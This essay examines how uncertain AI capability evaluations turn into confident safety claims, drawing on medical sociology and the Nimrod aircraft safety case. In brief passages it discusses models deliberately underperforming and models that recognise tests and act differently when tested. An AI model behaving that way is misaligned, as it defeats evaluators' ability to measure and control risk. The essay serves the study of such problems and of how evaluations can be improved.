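# How safety evaluators turn uncertain capability evidence into confident safety claims

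## What capability evaluations measure and what safety claims assert

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon, by breaking into computer networks, or by automating the research that leads to stronger models. The companies that develop the most advanced models run these tests before a release, and some let outside organisations run their own. The company then publishes a conclusion, usually a short one, such as that the risk is very low or that the model did not reach the level of ability at which the company had promised extra safeguards.

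Getting from a capability test to a safety claim takes a good deal of inference, and the claim may be overconfident, meaning that it goes further than the evidence supports. Sociologists have found this in some of what doctors tell patients. It matters in AI, as in medicine, because people act on the conclusion without seeing the results behind it. Claims that a system is dangerous can be overconfident as easily as claims that it is safe.

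### Tests, thresholds and documents

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, which is only one of the factors that determine harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on what the user intends, where the model runs and what filters screen its answers. Ability also differs from inclination, since a model may be able to explain how to culture a pathogen and still refuse every request to do so. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause harm, rather than its capabilities.

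For misuse, the most important quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Measuring it takes a trial with human participants and a comparison group. Such trials are slow and expensive, so many evaluators test the model alone, on questions or practice tasks, and infer the uplift from the results.

Developers connect results to action through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or take other action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first released in September 2023 and revised many times since, is one of the older voluntary frameworks that use such thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

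Developers' safety conclusions appear in several kinds of document. A system card, or model report, describes the tests run on a particular model and the developer's safety conclusions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers the model's skill at software engineering and office work, tests of its safeguards, honesty and capacity for sabotage, and dangerous-capability evaluations. Not all developers publish system cards; *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as uneven. Anthropic also issues a periodic Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic risk from all its models together.

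A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and aviation, railways and other industries then adopted them. Safety cases are useful because the author has to write down the steps between evidence and conclusion, where a reader can challenge them.

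Anthropic has recently changed how it states its conclusions about risk. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of part of the system card for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, explains that the version of the scaling policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on a yes-or-no finding at each threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. Accordingly, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims that one thing is "unlikely" and another "very unlikely". Graded words can express doubt that a yes or no would hide, but they are harder to check because tests don't produce scores like "somewhat unlikely", so someone has to translate the results into those words.

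### Who does the testing

Developers do most safety evaluations themselves, on their own models, and they have the best access and the most at stake. Several outside groups also do this work. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long technical tasks and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research is a safety lab known for testing whether models deceive or scheme against the people running them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models from many companies, and it started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Specialist groups test for particular dangers, such as biological ones in the case of SecureBio.

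In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Three kinds of claim

An evaluator can conclude that a model has a dangerous ability, that it lacks the ability, or that the evidence is inconclusive. These conclusions need very different amounts of support.

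To show that a model can do something, one clean success is enough. If it breaks into the test network, it can break into that network, and no number of earlier failures changes this. (Whether it could break into a bank is another matter.)

A rule-out claim, which states that a model lacks a given dangerous ability, is the hardest safety claim to support. Taken literally, it covers every way of phrasing the request, every tool a user might attach, any number of attempts, and techniques that people will discover only after release. Evaluators can test only some of these cases, but a single success in any of them would refute the claim. A rule-out claim therefore always rests partly on an argument that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

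Developers have relied on "inability" arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it crosses none of the capability thresholds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that most early safety cases would use them. The same paper lists other routes, such as arguing that control measures would stop a capable model from doing harm, and expects inability arguments to become less central in the long run. Feakins and colleagues think the reasoning is inadequate even now. In their reading, much of the AI literature presents a system as safe because the developer could not find problems at deployment. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument for its safety.

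The last claim is that testers cannot rule the ability out. It describes the evidence more than the model. Developers often pair it with a precautionary classification, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because they cannot show that it has not. Anthropic built this into its policy early. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the company's commitment to demonstrate that certain "red line" capabilities are absent or, failing that, to act as if they were present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers similarly released models with added safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop weapons.

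The claim that a developer "cannot rule out" a capability is the easiest of the three to defend, but evaluators who test badly enough can never rule anything out. The claim also fits both a model that almost certainly lacks the capability and one that almost certainly has it. Without some account of how hard the evaluators looked and what they saw, readers learn what the developer decided but very little about the model.

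### Four sources of doubt

Start with too few trials. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times and fails every time. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

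A model that succeeds on 14% of attempts would still fail all 20 trials in about one test out of twenty. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would do so more than a third of the time. For some threats, 5% is a high rate, because a user who can try 100 times and recognise success has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Running more trials lowers the upper bound on the success rate, but slowly. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 3% after 100 straight failures, and it takes 299 to get it below 1%.

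The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that the evaluators gave the model a fair chance at the right task. If a broken tool spoiled all 20 attempts, the bound of 14% is meaningless, and a bound of 1% from 299 attempts with the same tool would be too.

That sort of failure is called weak elicitation. Elicitation means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to try to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it can only write text may pass once it can run commands and read the error messages. Apollo Research called attention to this problem in 2024, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a capability claim which leaves out the elicitation is "just a claim about a testing configuration". Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic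 coding evals* (2026) found that changes in computing set-up alone could move coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models.

Elicitation also assumes that the model is trying to do well. If it can underperform on purpose, every statement about its ability carries an error that nobody can measure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this concern about a worked safety case, which addresses it with controls that do not depend on knowing how capable the model is.

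A test may also measure something other than the real threat. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from 11 countries, defines validity as how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, gives an example from biology. A model may be good at spotting errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols, but that is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose own experiment has just failed, though the two skills may overlap. Batalis also asks the reader to name the capital of Laos, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. The second question can be answered by elimination, and so can some multiple-choice questions that test for dangerous knowledge.

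Even when an evaluation tests the right task, it is hard to extrapolate from the result to the real world. A model that takes over an undefended practice network may get caught in a real company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. The report notes that benchmark results often seem to overstate what models can do in practice, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

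That last problem has been measured, at least in tests of behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the results for it.

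When a model has zero successes, too few trials can only make it look weaker than it is, and poor elicitation usually does the same. An unrepresentative task, or a practice environment unlike the real one, can make it look either weaker or stronger. A rule-out claim has to answer all four doubts, but the confidence interval reported with a score typically addresses only the number of trials.

### How doubt drops out on the way to publication

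Evaluators generally know these problems well, but their doubts can still fail to reach the reader. Organisation theory calls this "uncertainty absorption", which means passing on an inference without the evidence and doubts behind it. James March and Herbert Simon discussed it in *Organizations* (1958).

In an invented example, the engineer who ran the 20 failed attempts reports that the model failed every time and that one of the tools kept crashing. The team's summary leaves out the crashing tool and the 14%, and says "the model could not complete the task". The chapter on cyberattacks then concludes that the model lacks the ability, and the opening page of the system card says that the risk is low. Each person has shortened the previous person's text without lying.

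Organisations need summaries of evaluation results. A chief executive or a minister has no time to read transcripts, and any summary must leave out some caveats. The harm comes when readers treat the summary as the finding itself and have no evidence in front of them to check it against. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, makes roughly this complaint. It argues that the companies publish results that often look strong, but usually do not explain why those results indicate safety.

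To trace how evidence became a safety claim, it helps to ask what the evaluators observed, what they inferred from it, what the developer published, and what outsiders later found. Batalis takes questions similar to the first two from graduate school journal clubs, where students asked of each paper what the authors had measured and which claims that supported. Comparing the inference with the published sentence shows whether doubt disappeared in the writing. The later findings show only partly whether the doubt mattered, because a claim can turn out true and still have been overconfident when the developer made it.

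How much outside evaluators can find depends on what developers let them see. Apollo Research notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently it often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

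Outside evaluators have since begun to get more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

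AI companies may not respond publicly when an outside evaluation finds a problem. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They judged 179 of the findings to show a significant risk. For 154 of those, they could find no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly tied to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, which the count would miss.

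## How doctors handle uncertainty: what sociologists observed

Doctors regularly have to tell patients what is wrong and what will happen next before anyone can be sure. Since the 1950s, sociologists have sat in on lectures, ward rounds and consultations to study how doctors do this, comparing what doctors thought with what they told patients. They found that some doctors sounded surer than they were, and that others still claimed to be unsure after they had made up their minds.

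### Training for uncertainty

The American sociologist Renée Fox observed students at Cornell University Medical College from 1953 to 1958, and published the essay "Training for Uncertainty" in 1957. Fox's *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* (1980) restates the three kinds of uncertainty that the students met. The first comes from a doctor's incomplete mastery of what is known, the second from the limits of medical knowledge, and the third from the difficulty of telling which of these one is facing. A student who can't explain a patient's fever may not have studied the relevant material, or medicine may not yet have an explanation. One student asked whether such a failure was "your fault" or "the fault of the field".

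AI evaluators face the same difficulty when a model scores zero, since either the model or the test may be at fault.

The students coped partly by learning more medicine and partly by learning to reason in probabilities. Over four years they came to accept that some doubt would never go away, and they grew more candid about it. They also became readier, in front of patients, to "feel and display sufficient 'certitude' to make decisions and reassure patients". Displaying certainty can be a performance, but Fox observed that the students also felt it, which means their own views had changed. She did not suggest that they were deceiving anyone. They still joked about uncertainty constantly, which she took as a sign that it troubled them.

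Before Cornell she had studied a research ward, Ward F-Second, whose physicians faced great and often tragic uncertainty. They laughed and took bets on diagnoses, on whether a treatment would work, and even on whether a patient would live. Accepting a bet requires weighing the odds, so these doctors could evidently express degrees of doubt to each other.

Donald Light thought Fox's account was incomplete. In his 1979 article, *Uncertainty and Control in Professional Training*, he argued that trainees learn to control uncertainty as well as tolerate it. They were unsure what their instructors wanted, how to diagnose, which treatment to choose and how patients would respond. Light had studied psychiatric residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists, at the Massachusetts Mental Health Center in the late 1960s. According to the Kirkus review of *Becoming Psychiatrists*, his book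 on the study, anxious newcomers met the sickest patients first, tried out different techniques and modelled themselves on a few supervisors.

Adopting a school of practice settled much of this uncertainty at once. A resident who took up psychoanalytic therapy, for instance, learned what to notice, how to describe it and what counted as good work. Light worried about that standard of good work, because a therapist who judges a case by technique can consider it well handled whether or not the patient improved. The resident feels more certain, but nobody has learned anything new about which treatments work.

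A later study found something similar among trainees in academic hospitals in Switzerland and the United States, who broadly adopted their supervisors' attitudes to uncertainty. *Understanding and managing uncertainty in health care* (Mackintosh and Armstrong, 2020) introduces the collection that includes this study.

### Atkinson's objection

The British sociologist Paul Atkinson went further than Light. In *Training for certainty* (1984), he argued that sociologists had made far too much of uncertainty in medical education, using Fox's work as his main example. As a corrective, he proposed that medical schools train students for certainty.

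Medical students spend years memorising anatomy and disease from textbooks that present them as settled, and then sit examinations that have right answers. On teaching rounds they often examine patients whose diagnosis the teacher already knows. His objection applies especially to Fox's first kind of uncertainty, because a student who despairs of ever learning everything in the textbook isn't doubting it and, if anything, assumes it is right.

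Atkinson concluded that certainty and uncertainty are two "attitudes" that the same person can hold at the same time, because they serve different practical and theoretical interests. An attitude in this sense is a way of attending to something, given what one is trying to do. A doctor can sincerely focus on contradictory trials when reviewing the research on back pain, and on what to prescribe when seeing a patient for ten minutes.

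Fox's observations fit this view quite well, since her students became more candid about doubt and more able to show certitude over the same years. She and Atkinson disagree largely about emphasis. More recent work by clinicians also supports Atkinson. *Coping with uncertainty in clinical practice* (Scott, Doust and colleagues, 2023) says that acting confidently while remaining uncertain "epitomises expert practice". For *How Physicians Manage Medical Uncertainty* (2021), Han, Strout and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians and trainees at one American teaching hospital. Some deliberately kept their ignorance in view, for example by double-checking, but found this distressing. They balanced it by ignoring some of what they didn't know or limiting how much they thought about it. The sample is small and comes from one hospital, but it shows people deliberately moving between the two attitudes.

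If Atkinson is right, the fact that an expert voiced doubt in one place and certainty in another proves very little about their honesty. Judging that also requires knowing what each statement was for, and whether the people who heard the certain one needed to know about the doubt to decide well.

### What doctors tell patients

Jay Katz, a psychoanalyst who taught at Yale Law School, thought that patients did need to be told about uncertainty. He argued this in his book *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* and in an article, *Why Doctors Don't Disclose Uncertainty* (both 1984). Katz noticed that doctors discuss uncertainty freely in the abstract but stop when they speak to patients. His best-known example is a conversation with a surgeon about breast cancer. The two men agreed that much was unknown about which treatment was best. But when they discussed a patient the surgeon had recently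 advised, Katz learned that he had passed quickly over the alternatives and pressed her to have one particular operation.

Uncertainty absorption normally takes several people. Katz's surgeon managed it alone, between one conversation and another.

Katz called the habit a "disregard of uncertainty" and offered several reasons for it, including tradition and fear. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient*, Katz traced non-disclosure back to the ancient Greeks and found that doctors had long justified it by the uncertainty of medicine, at a time when they had little to offer besides kind words. Capron's (1987) *Introduction to "The Silent World of Doctor and Patient"* describes Katz as urging doctors to overcome their fear of revealing doubts and to give up misguided ideas of benevolence.

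The reason that matters most for other professions is psychological. Katz held that people, including doctors, find it hard to keep their doubts in mind while they act. If so, a doctor who reassures a patient has often already reassured himself, and an outsider who looks for a lie will not find one.

Doubt can also go unreported because the doctor never made an estimate. The essay *Prognostication and Bioethics* distinguishes "foreseeing", a doctor's private estimate of how an illness will go, from "foretelling", which is telling the patient. Doctors tend to avoid both.

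The evidence since Katz is mixed on how often doctors keep their uncertainty from patients. *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000) analysed audiotapes of 216 patients' visits to 43 physicians at a university clinic. The physicians voiced uncertainty in 71% of the visits, much more often than Katz's account would suggest. But that figure doesn't show which doubts they voiced, and it is easier for a doctor to admit uncertainty about a sore knee than about a patient's survival.

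The figures on survival are much worse. Relias Media's *The One Thing Certain in the ICU Is Uncertainty*, a commentary on intensive care, cites the large SUPPORT trial, in which fewer than 20% of physicians discussed prognosis with seriously ill hospital patients. It also cites a study in which 80% of internists avoided the subject if the prognosis was not certain. The clinic and hospital figures measure different things, but they are consistent with doctors sharing small doubts and holding back large ones.

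### Doubt as a tool

Katz had in mind doctors who know less than they let on, but Fred Davis's *Uncertainty in Medical Prognosis* (1960) had already described doctors who knew more than they told families. Davis followed 14 urban families in which a child had caught paralytic polio. In the first weeks, nobody could tell how much movement the child would recover. Within about three months, the doctors and physiotherapists could usually judge fairly well what disability would remain, but the parents still heard that it was too early to say.

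Davis called the first kind of doubt clinical and the second functional. Functional uncertainty spared the staff long and painful conversations and left parents to work out the truth gradually for themselves. Some doctors may have thought this kinder, but it meant that families went on planning for a recovery the hospital no longer expected.

Davis compared what doctors believed with what they told the family, which gives four combinations. A doctor who knows the outcome can share it or evade the question, and one who doesn't know can admit it or give a confident answer anyway. The family can't tell from the words alone whether "We can't say yet" is an honest admission or an evasion, or whether a confident answer is based on knowledge.

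Expressing doubt can still be useful to clinicians. In one of the studies that Mackintosh and Armstrong introduce, staff who assess people for Alzheimer's disease deliberately invoked uncertainty to give what they saw as good care. The doubt was real, since a mild memory problem may or may not get worse, and it also justified "watchful waiting". Jutel (2021), in *Uncertainty and the inconvenient facts of diagnosis*, studies patients whose complaints fit no diagnosis. She argues that calling such cases "uncertain" can protect medicine's system of diagnosis, because it suggests that the right category exists and the doctor has yet to find it, and leaves out the possibility that the categories are inadequate.

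Davis's finding is a reason not to automatically prefer experts who admit doubt. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability in its model may already have formed a view and found it more convenient to leave the question open. Checking this requires some record of what the company's own evaluators believed at the time.

### How a field becomes certain

In her sociology dissertation, *Scientific theories as going concerns*, Susan Leigh Star (1983) asked how a whole field could become certain of something when the people doing the daily work were not. She studied the British researchers who established between 1870 and 1906 that particular functions belong to particular areas of the brain. She read the physiologist David Ferrier's laboratory notebooks and the patient records of a London hospital for paralysis and epilepsy.

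The evidence was poor. To locate the source of an epileptic fit, doctors needed to know where in the body the twitching began. But fits often came at night, and sleepy attendants ran in with a candle, kept the patient safe and calmed the ward before they tried to fill in a sheet recording which muscles had moved first. Ferrier, working in a laboratory nearby, damaged or electrically stimulated the brains of monkeys. He often couldn't tell whether a limb was moving or merely twitching, or whether a paralysis came from the damaged area or from the shock of the operation.

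According to Star, certainty grew out of this because the two groups relied on each other's evidence. Doctors who were unsure what a tumour had done to a patient could cite the animal experiments, and physiologists who were unsure about the animals could cite the patients. Each group knew the weaknesses of its own evidence and assumed the other's was stronger.

She developed the argument in a 1985 article, *Scientific Work and Uncertainty*, which describes several other ways local doubts became general certainty. Researchers generalised from a few cases. They replaced their mixed cases with an ideal type, much as an atlas shows a standard brain that no patient has. They also turned questions about whether the theory was true into questions about technique, such as whether an operation had been clean enough to count.

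She called the finished theory "robust" because people in many lines of work used it, and "obdurate" because outsiders could not publicly replicate how it had been built. Its parts also became harder to separate over time, so a critic who attacked one had to contend with all of them. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, whom the movement treated as a symbolic leader, said he was neither a "universaliser" nor a "localiser" and complained that people had attacked him as both.

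Damage to particular areas of the brain does impair particular abilities, so the broad idea turned out to be right. But Star showed that the field's members became certain of it faster than their evidence justified, which can happen with true theories as well as false ones.

Recent research finds much the same thing in ordinary health care, with forms and targets in place of atlases. Mackintosh and Armstrong use the phrase "synthesising certainty" when discussing what their collection of studies means for practice, and several of the studies describe how staff reach firm conclusions from incomplete evidence. Clinical psychologists use a scoring scale to help decide who should receive therapy, largely before they have met the patient. Memory clinics count low scores on cognitive tests as evidence of Alzheimer's disease, although it is unclear whether the patient's symptoms will progress. In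 general practice, the documents and performance measures that organise the prevention of heart disease end up overriding patients' doubts about taking preventive drugs. The researchers who studied this don't blame the staff, whose working day is arranged so that a patient's hesitation has little influence.

Careful wording of accurate results can have the same effect. Hatch (2017), in *Uncertainty in medicine*, criticises the published summary of a paper on breast cancer drugs. Its conclusion first reported "significantly higher" rates of disease-free survival, a difference of 4%, and then added that overall survival was no higher. Hatch had no complaint about the trial's design. The order of the two findings and the word "significantly", which many readers take to mean "large", gave the impression of a clear benefit.

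### Mechanisms to look for elsewhere

None of these habits depends on anything specific to medicine. If AI developers or other organisations have the same habits, the documents should show signs of them.

- People adopt a method and then judge their work by whether they followed it, as Light's residents did. The trace is a conclusion that cites the tests completed and has little to say about what they found.
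- Experts state a doubt to colleagues and drop it for outsiders, like Katz's surgeon. To find this, compare a technical chapter with the summary or announcement written for everyone else.
- One group borrows certainty from another, as Star's doctors and physiologists did. Follow the reference back, and see whether the group that produced the result was equally sure of it.
- A cut-off or standard category replaces a range of cases. Look for results close to the line, and for cases that the authors set aside as technical failures.
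- Authors put the reassuring half of a mixed result first. Reversing the order of the two halves is a quick way to see how much work the order was doing.
- Someone keeps an open question open because it is useful, as in Davis's polio wards. The same phrase then turns up in report after report, with no word on what evidence would settle the matter.

A trace of this kind is a reason to look more closely, but an innocent explanation is often possible. For example, any summary has to put one finding first, and some questions stay open for years.

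### The doctors' defence

Doctors can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that someone has to decide. Scott and colleagues cite a study of 592 patients who arrived breathless at an American emergency department. Almost a third had no diagnosis after the full set of standard tests, but the staff still had to treat them or send them home. A doctor who thinks one disease is 60% likely and another 40% may have to prescribe the full treatment for the first.

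This is an argument for firm action but not for firm claims, since the doctor can prescribe without hesitation and still mention the other disease. The danger is that the patient takes the prescription as proof of the diagnosis and doesn't come back when the drug fails.

Doctors also argue that doubt can harm the patient. "Informed Consent May be Hazardous to Health", a 1979 article quoted by Fox, pointed out that suggestion can produce side effects as well as relief. In principle, a patient who hears a list of possible complications may develop some of them as a result. Thomas Duffy, a professor of medicine at Yale, defended the older tradition against Katz. In Capron's summary, Duffy held that illness makes people vulnerable, that they do best with a trustworthy guide, and that Katz's stress on autonomy would leave them more isolated. Duffy also thought medicine was certain enough that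 the disclosure Katz wanted was neither realistic nor necessary.

That last point looks weak today. Hatch points to "medical reversal", in which well-designed trials overturn treatments that doctors had used with confidence. The fear of harm has some basis, but doctors have also overrated it. Capron recalls that in the 1960s many physicians believed that cancer patients would give up hope, or even kill themselves, if they learned the diagnosis. A 1961 study found that this belief rested on conviction and emotion, with little evidence.

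Most patients and families tell researchers that they want to know what doctors expect. In the intensive-care study that Relias Media discusses, most relatives making decisions for critically ill patients wanted doctors to disclose their estimates in full, even if the estimates might be wrong. Most also understood that uncertainty was unavoidable, though a minority preferred not to hear the estimates.

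Patients who want the truth may still react badly to it. Gutheil, Bursztajn and Brodsky (1984), in *Malpractice Prevention Through The Sharing Of Uncertainty*, observe that anxious patients come to a doctor partly for the reassurance of certainty, and that doubt can alienate doctor and patient from each other if both become defensive. In a 2018 experiment with written scenarios, Viraj Bhise and colleagues found that parents trusted a doctor less when the doctor said outright that the diagnosis was uncertain than when the doctor conveyed the same doubt by naming the likely possibilities. Scott and colleagues reviewed the wider research and conclude that disclosure can strengthen the relationship if the doctor does it well. They recommend telling the patient which changes to watch for and how to get help. Anxiety and loss of trust become more likely the longer the uncertainty lasts.

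Overall, the evidence supports choosing words carefully much more than it supports saying nothing. A doctor who says "It's probably a virus, but come back if the fever lasts past Thursday" admits doubt and tells the patient what to do about it.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A doctor sees many similar cases and often learns how they turned out. One medical student whom Han and colleagues interviewed described starting a patient on a blood-pressure drug without being sure it was the right one, checking again after three or four weeks, and trying another if the first had failed. A family doctor may do this hundreds of times, and each return visit tests the doctor's judgement. The feedback is incomplete, since a patient who leaves an emergency department may never come back. But some of what looks like overconfidence in an experienced doctor is justified by experience with past cases.

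People who evaluate AI models for catastrophic dangers get very little of this. Each new model differs from the last, and the harms are rare or have never happened. If no biological attack follows a model's release, the model may have been incapable of helping, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A doctor may also not know why a patient recovered, but can compare the case with many others. AI evaluators may therefore share doctors' habits but have less experience to justify them.

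Evaluators can give the same model the same task a thousand times, or change one tool and start again, which no doctor can do with a patient. Further testing should therefore be able to reduce more of an evaluator's doubt than a doctor's, at least about what the model does in the test.

The doctors' defence also applies only partly to developers. Developers have to decide whether to release a model, so they can fairly say that some decision is unavoidable. It is much harder for them to argue that disclosing doubt causes harm, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when a reader learns that its tests were inconclusive, whereas a patient's symptoms may get worse on hearing bad news. Publishing the exact weak points of a safeguard could help an attacker, which is a reason to withhold some details but still publish the overall degree of doubt.

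Finally, a patient can ask the doctor "how sure are you?" and watch the doctor's face. Someone who reads a system card usually can't question the people who ran the tests, so the card has to include any doubts the reader needs to know about.

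## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and methods for stating doubt

A good safety case gives reasons for doubting a machine as well as for trusting it. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is one of the best-documented failures of the method. An inquiry established who had written, read and signed it. Outsiders usually learn less than that about an AI developer's safety claims. Safety engineers have developed ways to state doubts so that they are less likely to get lost, and some researchers now want AI developers to adopt them.

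### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

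Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and run back into a compartment with a very hot air duct. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no fire-extinguishing system.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister with long experience of aviation cases, to examine the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the accident. The review had no statutory powers, and its staff, some of them on loan from the Ministry of Defence, worked in ministry premises. Pennington nevertheless thought, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, that its conclusions and its naming of the people at fault left no doubt about its independence.

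### Open hazards and a signed safety case

Three organisations took part in the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser.

When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures appear in the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. The two categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. For example, hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the hot duct, was both open and unclassified.

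The doubt about the duct was therefore recorded two years before the accident, but it was not conveyed at the handover meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression at those meetings that the task was complete and ready for signature. He also found that the company deliberately withheld the number of hazards it had left unresolved, many of which had only a vague recommendation that "further work" was needed.

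The project team signed without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed without reading any of them. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the handover as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself, and it classified H73 as "Tolerable". The team's leader later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". Army Technology reported that he thought it should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action.

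This is uncertainty absorption, but it is unusual in two ways. Haddon-Cave judged the omission deliberate, and the recipients of the summary also had the full reports, where they could have found the open hazards. Each organisation seems to have drawn comfort from the others' involvement, much as Star's doctors and physiologists did, but an independent adviser's signature on work it has not read is no evidence that the work is sound.

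Some of what the safety case asserted was also false. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, lists several errors:

- The case claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. No such system existed there.
- It described the hot duct as in use only while the engines were starting. In fact crews used it throughout a flight to run extra air conditioning.
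- It relied on insulation around the hot pipes, although the insulation had gaps and some sections had none.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had recorded 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

Someone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon. But hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, knew the safety case existed, and the complete version could be read only on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

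### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they thought their job was just to document its safety. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that he called the work "archaeological", because they dug up old design records to show that the aircraft was safe and did not look for ways it might not be.

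Thirty years without a fire of this kind is some evidence of safety, but it has the same weakness as 20 failed attempts at a hacking task, because a rare event may not have happened yet. The aircraft had also changed, so much of that record came from before it had the combination of parts that probably destroyed XV230. Its makers fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended it for the air conditioning in about 1979, and made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. The RAF then flew the fleet much harder from the late 1990s.

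The manual adds that it is "at least as likely as not" that no component failed on the day of the accident. If fuel did overflow through the valve, both the valve and the duct were working as designed, so testing each against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Such claims are easy to make in hindsight, but his is more convincing than most. A careful reader of the open hazards in the actual case would have learned that nobody had finished assessing a very hot pipe near fuel, and the false statement about fire suppression could have been checked at the time by looking inside the aircraft. The case had missed the route by which the fuel probably reached the duct, however, so that reader would not have learned about every danger.

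On the day the Nimrod Review appeared, BAE Systems (2009) acknowledged mistakes in its own safety review, expressed deep regret for the deaths and said it had already applied the lessons.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted them shorter, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and the old name assumes safety. In Haddon-Cave's (2009) statement *Nimrod Review*, issued that December, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last, however, and the regulator's own manual still calls them safety cases. (Anthropic's Risk Reports have a title closer to the one he wanted.)

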